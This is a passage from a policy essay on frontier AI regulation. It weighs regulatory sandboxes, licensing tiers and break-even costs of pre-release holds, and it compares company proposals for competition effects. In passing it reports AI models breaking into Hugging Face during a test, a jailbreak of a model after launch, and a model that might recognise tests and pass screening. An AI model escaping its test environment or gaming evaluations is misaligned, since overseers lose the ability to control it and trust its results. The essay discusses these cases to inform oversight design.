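3. *Testing.* The start-up gets a restricted authorisation and offers the app to a limited number of customers for six months, reporting regularly.
4. *Exit.* It submits a final report. Many firms then apply for permanent authorisation, while others change their business or learn that they don't need authorisation.

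A sandbox can offer up to four separate benefits:

- advice on what the rules require
- a temporary waiver of some rules
- protection from fines during the trial
- a signal to investors that a regulator has looked at the firm

Few schemes offer all four, and a government can provide some of them without a sandbox.

### Evidence from British finance

Cornelli and colleagues measured whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted 118 firms in the first five rounds, between November 2016 and April 2019, and their main analysis covers 56 of them.

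The FCA picked promising firms, which might have raised more money anyway. The study therefore compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. If one start-up entered in June 2017 and another in July 2018, the second firm's results in the year between show how a firm good enough to be admitted does without the sandbox.

After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results.

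The 15% figure is the less reliable one. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. To get around this, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, but that makes the result depend on whether they measure in dollars or thousands of dollars. Other methods also showed a gain, and the increase in the chance of raising money doesn't have this problem.

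Selection remains a concern. Earlier and later entrants had similar funding trends before entry, which is reassuring, but founders may apply when they are ready to launch, which is also when they look for investors. The second comparison matched firms on age, industry, location and similar facts, but couldn't match them on the quality of their ideas, which the FCA was judging.

The pattern of gains suggests that both the advice and the signal to investors helped. Small and young firms gained the most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who usually know less about a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less advice.

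The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that admitted firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that the scheme also had benefits beyond the firms taking part.

These results are hard to scale up to frontier AI. Dunmore spends $700,000 in about four days. If Harrow, the larger challenger, raised 15% more on a $300 million deal, it would gain $45 million, enough to cover 22 days of its spending. But an investor putting in $300 million can pay engineers to examine the company, so a regulator's signal would probably add less.

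### The AI schemes

| | EU national sandboxes | UK AI Growth Lab | US SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Due by 2 August 2027; Spain's already running | Choosing or starting its first group | Proposed |
| Participants | 12 systems in Spain | About a dozen | No limit in the bill |
| Length | Varies | About nine months | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Main benefit | Advice and protection from fines | Advice | Waivers and protection from fines |

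The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that a year earlier, in August 2025, only Spain's sandbox was operating and sixteen countries had announced no plans. The EU has since postponed the deadline by a year, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

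The *AI Growth Lab* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked for views on a sandbox that would change rules for selected AI products, but the lab that the government launched in June 2026 only gives advice, starting with legal services. *AI Growth Lab case studies* gives the example of a law firm that wants to know whether it may train an AI tool on its clients' files. The firm can put the question to several regulators together instead of asking them one by one.

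Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reports that the lab can't create exemptions from the law. Participants receive no funding either. The government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* warns that taking part doesn't amount to approval or endorsement, which weakens the signal to investors.

Waivers would come later, through the Regulating for Growth Bill. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promises that the new powers will be ready to use in 2027. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a government guide for businesses, says that companies will likely be able to apply only after somebody has identified a law that blocks a product and the government has then legislated for a sandbox. Dunmore has eleven months of cash and might run out before applications opened.

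In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which would let companies ask the White House science office to waive federal regulations for an AI product. The office would have 14 days to pass an application to the agency responsible for the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If the agency didn't answer, the office would presume the agency had no objection. This resembles deemed clearance, in which a regulator's silence ends a waiting period, but here the company would be exempted from a rule.

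A successful applicant would then receive a written agreement within 45 days. If everyone used all the time allowed, with no extensions, Dunmore would wait 149 days and spend about $25 million before the waiver took effect. During the trial, Dunmore would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, but agencies couldn't fine it for breaking the waived rule as long as it kept to the agreement.

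Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, notes that the programme couldn't waive acts of Congress or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. Kraus also lists Utah and Texas among the places with AI sandboxes running or on the way. Utah's law, as first enacted, allowed 12-month trials with one extension, and Texas's allows up to 36 months. A state can waive only its own rules, so neither scheme could release Dunmore from a federal licence.

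### Would any of this help a frontier developer?

These schemes mostly serve companies that use AI in a particular product. Spain's sandbox takes high-risk systems, so it could help a company that builds a recruitment tool on Dunmore's model, and Dunmore would then gain a customer. But the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so Dunmore would still have to run the same tests and submit the same reports to the Commission.

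A sandbox with only a dozen places would still have room for every challenger near the frontier, if the government reserved the places for those companies. It would be far too small to serve the thousands of firms building products on frontier models.

A more basic problem is that a small trial limits the harm from a savings app but not from a frontier model. If 1,000 customers try the app with £200 each, they can lose at most £200,000, and the start-up can set that sum aside. Even in a small trial of a frontier model, one user could cause a disaster with its instructions for making a pathogen. A model can also cause harm without any customers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

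Restricting a trial to customers whose identities the company has checked would still reduce misuse. The provisional licence for 50 business customers, suggested earlier for when a licensing decision is late, works this way. It would be safe only if Dunmore had already secured the weights and officials had run at least a first check for dangerous abilities.

A frontier sandbox could therefore waive paperwork, such as the format of a report, but should leave security and testing duties in place. The SANDBOX Act doesn't make this distinction. It covers almost any federal regulation, including those Congress has ordered an agency to write. If Congress required a licence for frontier models but left the tests to regulations, a developer couldn't get the licence itself waived, but it could ask to skip the tests. Any licensing statute should expressly rule this out.

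Advice is the safest benefit to offer frontier developers. If officials publish it, as a licensing authority could, other companies can read it without a place in the sandbox.

### How sandboxes go wrong

Officials who choose sandbox participants can favour companies they know or like. Cornelli and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* article warning of an uneven playing field between start-ups inside the sandbox and those outside. They also cite Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who worried that regulators running a sandbox could become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

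The SANDBOX Act would add to this risk by letting the White House science office overturn an agency's refusal to grant a waiver. According to Kraus, the office could propose a waiver itself, appeal if the agency rejected it, and then decide its own appeal. Any company could apply to use a waiver the office had proposed, which is one safeguard. But a waiver that a company requested would cover only that company, so Congress should open such waivers to similar companies too.

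Large firms can also take sandbox places. Lloyds and HSBC, two of Britain's biggest banks, took part in the FCA's sandbox, and seven firms entered more than once. The new British sandboxes will also be open to large companies. Admitting some could be useful, since officials may learn more from a product with millions of potential users. But incumbents can afford lawyers and need free advice less. Reserving at least half the places for small firms seems a fair compromise.

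If more qualified firms apply than a scheme can take, officials could choose among them by lottery. This would leave less room for favouritism. It would also make the scheme easier to evaluate because, if 30 qualified firms applied for 12 places, only chance would determine which 12 got in and which 18 did not. Twelve firms are too few for a precise result, but combining several rounds would give better evidence than anyone has now.

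Waivers can also last longer than a trial should. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company could keep one for up to ten years, because the science office would have to grant up to four two-year renewals unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken its agreement. Each year the office would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could act on it through a fast procedure that avoids the filibuster.

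If no serious accidents happen during a sandbox trial, that is only weak evidence that the waived rule can be repealed for everyone. Suppose each firm that skips a precaution has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. Twelve such firms could operate in a sandbox for two years and have a 79% chance of no serious accident. If the government then dropped the requirement and 1,000 firms stopped taking the precaution, they would have about ten serious accidents a year. Regulators also choose sandbox firms carefully and watch them closely, so other firms may have accidents more often.

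The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a mechanism for broad deregulation. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes Cruz's answer that a sandbox is "not a free pass". Cruz is right that much of the law would still apply, but the renewals and the fast track go well beyond what a trial needs. In August 2026 a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove similar provisions from a second bill, the CLARITY Act, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

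Britain plans its own quick route from trial to permanent law. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* compares it to a very large "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change acts of Parliament without passing a new one. The article welcomes the plan, arguing that Parliament legislates too slowly for new technology. Going through Parliament is worth the delay for rules that guard against rare disasters.

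### Other kinds of help

Governments can also reduce a challenger's costs without limiting help to a few chosen companies. Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites British surveys in which the smallest firms spent about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. That figure overstates Dunmore's problem, since a company with its 80 staff usually counts as medium-sized.

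The table compares several kinds of help. The prices are assumptions.

| Help | Saving for Dunmore | Days of its spending |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving a $2m fee | $2m | 12 |
| A week on 5,000 public AI chips, at $2 per chip per hour | $1.7m | 10 |
| A free government test with 800 novices, at $2,000 each | $1.6m | 10 |
| A shared safety filter instead of building one | $2.5m | 15 |
| A review that ends 30 days sooner | $5m | 30 |

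*Public computing power* helps more with testing than with training. Dunmore's model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each of the 5,000 chips did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, retraining the model would take the cluster almost two years. A safety test that used 1% as much computing would take a week. Officials would still have to decide who gets the chips, so they can show favouritism just as they can with a sandbox.

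*Free government evaluation* saves developers money and may also reassure investors, much as admission to the FCA's sandbox seems to have done. Unlike a place in a sandbox, it is available to every developer, and it shows investors how the model performed, not just that officials liked the application. A bad result could scare investors away, but with good reason. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee wants the federal government to have a role in testing.

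*Shared safety tools* could include filters, test questions and security plans. A trick that defeats a shared filter would work on every model that relies on it, so developers should be free to add their own safeguards, and whoever maintains the filter needs staff to repair it quickly. Incumbents have the best tools and little reason to give them to competitors, so a government might have to buy or build them.

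*Government contracts* could give a challenger both income and credibility. Britain's chancellor has promised to make the state an early customer of fast-growing companies. A contract worth $1 million a month would cover a fifth of Dunmore's spending and make its cash last almost fourteen months instead of eleven. The government should buy only after testing the model, and should keep the purchasing office separate from the regulator, which might otherwise hesitate to restrict a product that other departments depend on.

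## Choosing a tier: safety gained against competition lost

Free tests and early contracts can make a rule easier for a challenger to afford, but a government still has to decide how strict the rule should be. The choice depends partly on which harm it most wants to prevent, because no tier prevents every harm.

### Which tier could prevent which harm

| How the harm arises | Mildest tool that could prevent it | What officials would have to do |
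|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse a hosted model | Waiting period | Test the safeguards and have weak ones repaired before launch |
| A developer publishes dangerous weights | Waiting period backed by a fast court | Get an order before publication |
| Somebody steals the weights | Training licence | Inspect security before the training run |
| A developer loses control of a model it uses internally | Training or internal-use licence | Check how the company contains the model |
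| A developer nobody knew about builds a dangerous model | None | Find the developer first |

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of a model that criminals would want. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it found thousands of high-severity software flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. The state reporting laws wouldn't have helped, because a developer's public report is due only at release. With a 30-day waiting period, officials could warn software makers, who could repair the worst flaws before launch.

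Officials could also use those 30 days to attack the model's safeguards. The government received a report of a jailbreak of Fable 5 within three days of its launch, so a month of testing might have revealed the problem sooner. But people will keep finding new jailbreaks after launch, so officials also need the power to have a hosted model withdrawn.

Officials can stop a release of model weights only before publication, because published weights cannot be recalled. A waiting period is enough if the release would break a law and a judge can act within days. If the evidence is still unclear when the period ends, the developer can publish, whereas under licensing it would still need approval. This is the best argument for licensing, but it applies only to open-weight models with dangerous abilities.

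A release review comes too late to prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. A training licence could hold every developer to the same security standard. A six-week wait would cost Harrow about $83 million at its usual rate of spending, so inspectors should inspect a company while it prepares the training run.

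Notification can give possible targets time to prepare after weights are stolen, though it can't bring the weights back. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require developers to report a theft within 15 days even if it had hurt nobody, which California's law does not require.

Loss of control can also happen before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Inspecting the test environment beforehand might have prevented the break-in.

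A model can also produce dangerous knowledge without escaping. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it still led to an emergency review group. A duty to notify officials of such discoveries would bind companies less willing to disclose them, and would cost a new entrant almost nothing until it made one.

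Officials could learn more about internal use from *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators might notice a risky experiment that the company didn't think to report.

No tier helps with a developer that officials can't find. Winter and Bullock give the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. To find such developers, officials need records from chip sellers and cloud companies, and tips from employees. A stricter tier could make the search harder by giving developers more reason to hide.

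### A break-even test for holding models

A hold before release is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs to delay every model that officials hold. Only catches that nobody else would have made count:

> catches per year × harm averted per catch > models held per year × cost of each delay

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of them dangerous. If officials hold all 20 and recognise a dangerous model half the time, they catch one every two years on average. If each delay costs $200 million, the delays cost $4 billion a year, so each catch must avert more than $8 billion in harm to justify the delays.

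Suppose instead that officials hold only the four riskiest models, which account for 80% of the danger. The delays cost $800 million a year, and officials catch 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 dangerous models a year. To break even, each catch has to avert only $2 billion in harm.

Extending the hold from those four models to all 20 would cost another $3.2 billion a year and catch 0.1 more dangerous models, so each extra catch would have to avert $32 billion in harm to justify the cost. A hold on all 20 models could therefore pass the $8 billion test and still be a worse choice than a hold on four.

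The result depends heavily on the reviewer's skill:

| Share of dangerous models caught | Harm each catch must avert, all 20 held | Harm each catch must avert, four held |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40bn | $10bn |
| 25% | $16bn | $4bn |
| 50% | $8bn | $2bn |
| 90% | $4.4bn | $1.1bn |

A good reviewer can still fall in the top row if developers also test well. If officials recognise half of the dangerous models, but developers would have caught four-fifths of those themselves, the hold stops only an additional 10% of dangerous models.

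The harm averted is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can yet say with confidence whether a dangerous model's chance of causing a disaster is 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and officials catch half of dangerous models, the choice of hold depends on that probability. At 1%, each catch averts $10 billion on average, and either hold is worth its cost. At 0.5%, each catch averts $5 billion and only the four-model hold is worth its cost, while at 0.1% neither hold is.

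A hold is more valuable when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a model would do $10 billion in damage over its lifetime. If its developer hosts it and would withdraw it after the first $1 billion, a hold prevents only that $1 billion in damage, which isn't enough to justify even the four-model hold. If the developer publishes the weights, a hold prevents the full $10 billion. Some harms are irreversible even with a hosted model, since nobody can recall a pathogen that a user has released.

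The test gives little guidance on human extinction, because if the possible loss is unlimited, even a tiny probability justifies any delay. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's benefits might be just as large, since a powerful system could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A hold of a few weeks would only postpone those benefits, so their reply is a stronger argument against a long ban than against a short review.

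The test also assumes that a dangerous model stays off the market once officials flag it. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the developer could release it anyway. If developers fixed or withheld 75% of flagged models, the threshold for the four-model hold would rise from $2 billion to about $2.7 billion.

### Adding the cost to competition

The $200 million cost per delay is a round figure. By the earlier estimates, a 30-day hold would cost Harrow about $40 million in lost sales and an incumbent about $380 million. Some of those sales would go to competitors, so society would lose less than the delayed company. But customers would also lose whatever the new model was worth to them beyond its price.

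The prospect of long or uncertain holds could also discourage investment in data centres. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that companies building $100 billion data centres expect to sell worldwide, which they can't do if the government approves only 100 customers.

An average also hides the possibility that a hold bankrupts a challenger. Suppose one of the four held models is Harrow's, the hold raises Harrow's chance of failing by 25 percentage points, and losing Harrow would cost customers $2 billion in higher prices. That adds $500 million to the annual cost, so each catch must avert $3.25 billion instead of $2 billion to justify the holds. OpenAI would have one fewer competitor if Harrow failed, yet even it argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

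Governments can limit the loss of competition by testing models earlier. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta rejects reviews before release. Meta proposes instead that developers give the government partly trained models, and technical staff to help, while training continues.

Suppose early access to the four riskiest models costs $20 million each instead of $200 million, but officials catch only a quarter of the dangerous ones because the finished models differ from those they tested. Each catch would then have to avert only $400 million in harm to justify the cost, but officials would catch 0.2 dangerous models a year instead of the 0.4 they would catch with the full hold. The full hold would be the better choice if each extra catch averted more than $3.6 billion in harm. A government that expects smaller harms should prefer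 something like Meta's plan, provided officials can act on what they find.

### Who favours which tier

Winter and Bullock would begin with reporting and transparency, then add audits, and meanwhile hire and train officials who could enforce stricter rules later. They oppose early FDA-style licensing because nobody can predict AI's development well and a bad rule is hard to undo. Their examples include a 1992 law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

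Notification burdens challengers least. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. But under notification alone, a developer can report a danger and release the model anyway. Winter and Bullock accept that stricter regulation may become necessary if serious dangers appear. They wrote in April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and supporters of stricter rules would argue that it is necessary now.

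Others would rely on private bodies that the government licenses. The proposed FRONTIER Act takes this approach for the largest developers, and OpenAI has backed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a broader version in which private regulators compete, and Ball has proposed another. Private bodies can be more flexible than a government agency, but Winter and Bullock note that both plans need a skilled government office to decide which private bodies are fit to regulate.

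Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, worries that the state's own ability to oversee AI could wither under such a system. Leicht also expects that a government might exempt models it considers important to national security, which could be the models that most need examining.

Developers might also choose the most lenient auditor. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, at least when the stakes are high. Google would use established audit firms, which would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Random assignment seems clearly better, since an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

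OpenAI also favours mandatory government tests. In September it asked Congress to require "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gate" suggests that a model that fails must wait, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy agenda doesn't address whether government testers could halt a release.

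On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. This would be a licence if a government office decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads the statement more cynically, as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Microsoft proposed full licensing in 2023, for both models and the data centres that train them. *Certified Safe* also makes a case for approval regulation, though in stages. Anthropic's position is close to these, as VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei now wants the government to have authority to block training or releases.

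Anthropic's June framework was more cautious. It offered lawmakers options for letting an agency block further releases if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or received a finding of significant catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, and could require it to sue to block a release instead of blocking it directly. With those limits, the power would be closer to merger review than to drug approval.

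At the other end, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would apply existing laws to particular uses of AI by default. Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", with the government enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. This approach requires the least paperwork from new entrants. Winter and Bullock reply that few people would apply this principle to private ownership of nuclear weapons, so a technology with comparable military uses will need some rules.

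Events in 2026 suggest another problem with having no special rules, which is that officials frightened by a model will improvise, as they did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In June, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting licensed. A Hoover Institution paper likewise describes an administration that generally resists oversight but still has interventionist impulses. Published rules may therefore be less risky for a challenger than unwritten ones.

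### What the companies would gain

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single model family, but that this wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

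Every large developer has something to gain from its own proposal. The last column is an inference from each company's business.

| Company | What it proposes | How it could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluations and a power to block releases | Competitors would have to match precautions it already takes |
| OpenAI | Audits and mandatory tests | It could plan launches around one set of national rules |
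| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | It would keep control of its release dates |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for models and data centres | Challengers might have to rent from large, licensed cloud companies |
| Meta | Early access but no review before release | Its launches would face no delay |

These interests don't make the proposals wrong, so it is more useful to check whom each rule would cover. Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Dunmore would be exempt despite its large training run. The framework would cover Calder, which has no revenue but spends billions, and Tarn, whose efficient model falls below the American compute thresholds. It would therefore be better targeted than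 the state laws, and it answers much of Sacks's objection.

The exemption also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise. For companies like Dunmore, the free screening test suggested earlier would address that risk more cheaply than audits.

Amodei has more recently suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. This would be much easier on a challenger than a hold on sales. Harrow could start selling its model the day it was finished, and only its research on the next one would slow down. The leaders would lose more, because they have the best models to do research with.

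Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so the gap between 14 days and 60 is understandable. But for the same reason, Anthropic would benefit from a law that made everyone else wait.

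A pause on AI self-improvement would be hard to enforce. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and who would decide that an internal model was safe enough for research. At a company where models write much of the code, officials would need evaluators working inside the company to know whether it had paused.

The companies also disagree about state laws. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard. A single standard would help challengers most, since every additional set of forms costs Dunmore about as much as it costs an incumbent. But Congress may not provide one soon. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported no agreement there on how to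 respond to the warnings.

### Combining the tiers

Most serious proposals mix tiers. They differ in what they assume people can measure.

| Design | Who has to wait | What it assumes about measuring danger |
|---|---|---|
| Notification for all, registration for large developers, a hold for a narrow class | Developers whose models a short test flags | A short test can find most dangerous models |
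| Anthropic's June framework | Nobody, unless the agency finds a listed failure | Independent evaluators can recognise a significant risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of the most capable models, until a deadline | Government testers can finish in time and describe the danger clearly |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based rule | Depends on the duties a legislature attaches | Danger appears first at companies that spend heavily |
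| Rules that start at a trigger | Nobody, until the trigger | Somebody will recognise the trigger in time |

Winter and Bullock suggest the last design as one way to keep rules flexible. A law could, for example, require licences only after a model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Challengers would have no extra duties until then. But officials would have to set up a licensing office just when they needed it, unless they had hired the staff beforehand.

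OpenAI's November statement refers to *perplexity* as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, so it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A law that based its thresholds on perplexity could restrict a harmless model and exempt a dangerous one.

Even a notification rule needs clear definitions. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report, according to Khan's review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). An unclear notification rule produces missing or useless reports, but this is a smaller problem than a safe model being kept off the market by an unclear licensing rule.

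The first design in the table is attractive because it delays few models, but its advantage depends on how well officials choose them. Suppose they hold four of 20 models and catch half of the dangerous ones they hold:

| Share of the danger in the four held models | Harm each catch must avert |
|---|---|
| 80% | $2bn |
| 50% | $3.2bn |
| 20% | $8bn |

If officials chose four of the 20 models at random, those four would account for 20% of the danger on average. The threshold would be $8 billion, the same as for holding all 20, and officials would miss most of the dangerous models.

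Screening also takes time. If a two-day test costs each of the other 16 developers $13 million, it adds about $210 million a year. If the held group contains 80% of the danger, each catch would then have to avert about $2.5 billion in harm instead of $2 billion, still far below the $8 billion threshold for holding everything.

Anthropic's framework relies less on a short test and more on independent evaluators, who regularly examine each covered developer and must judge whether a risk is "significant" after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. Until one does, two evaluators could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and being assigned the stricter one would hurt a challenger more than an incumbent.

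A mixed system is safer than any single measure when the measures fail for different reasons. A model that has learned to recognise tests might pass the screening, but an employee could still report what it did when the company used it internally. A start-up that spends too little to be required to register would still face the screening if it trained a large enough model. The extra measures place little burden on new entrants, provided that only flagged models have to wait.

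Officials could check whether the short test works by giving the full test each year to, say, four unflagged models chosen at random, without delaying their release. If one of the four turned out to be dangerous, the short test would be missing too much. Four clean results would be weaker evidence, since there might be only one dangerous model among the 16 unflagged ones, and officials would have a 75% chance of not choosing it.
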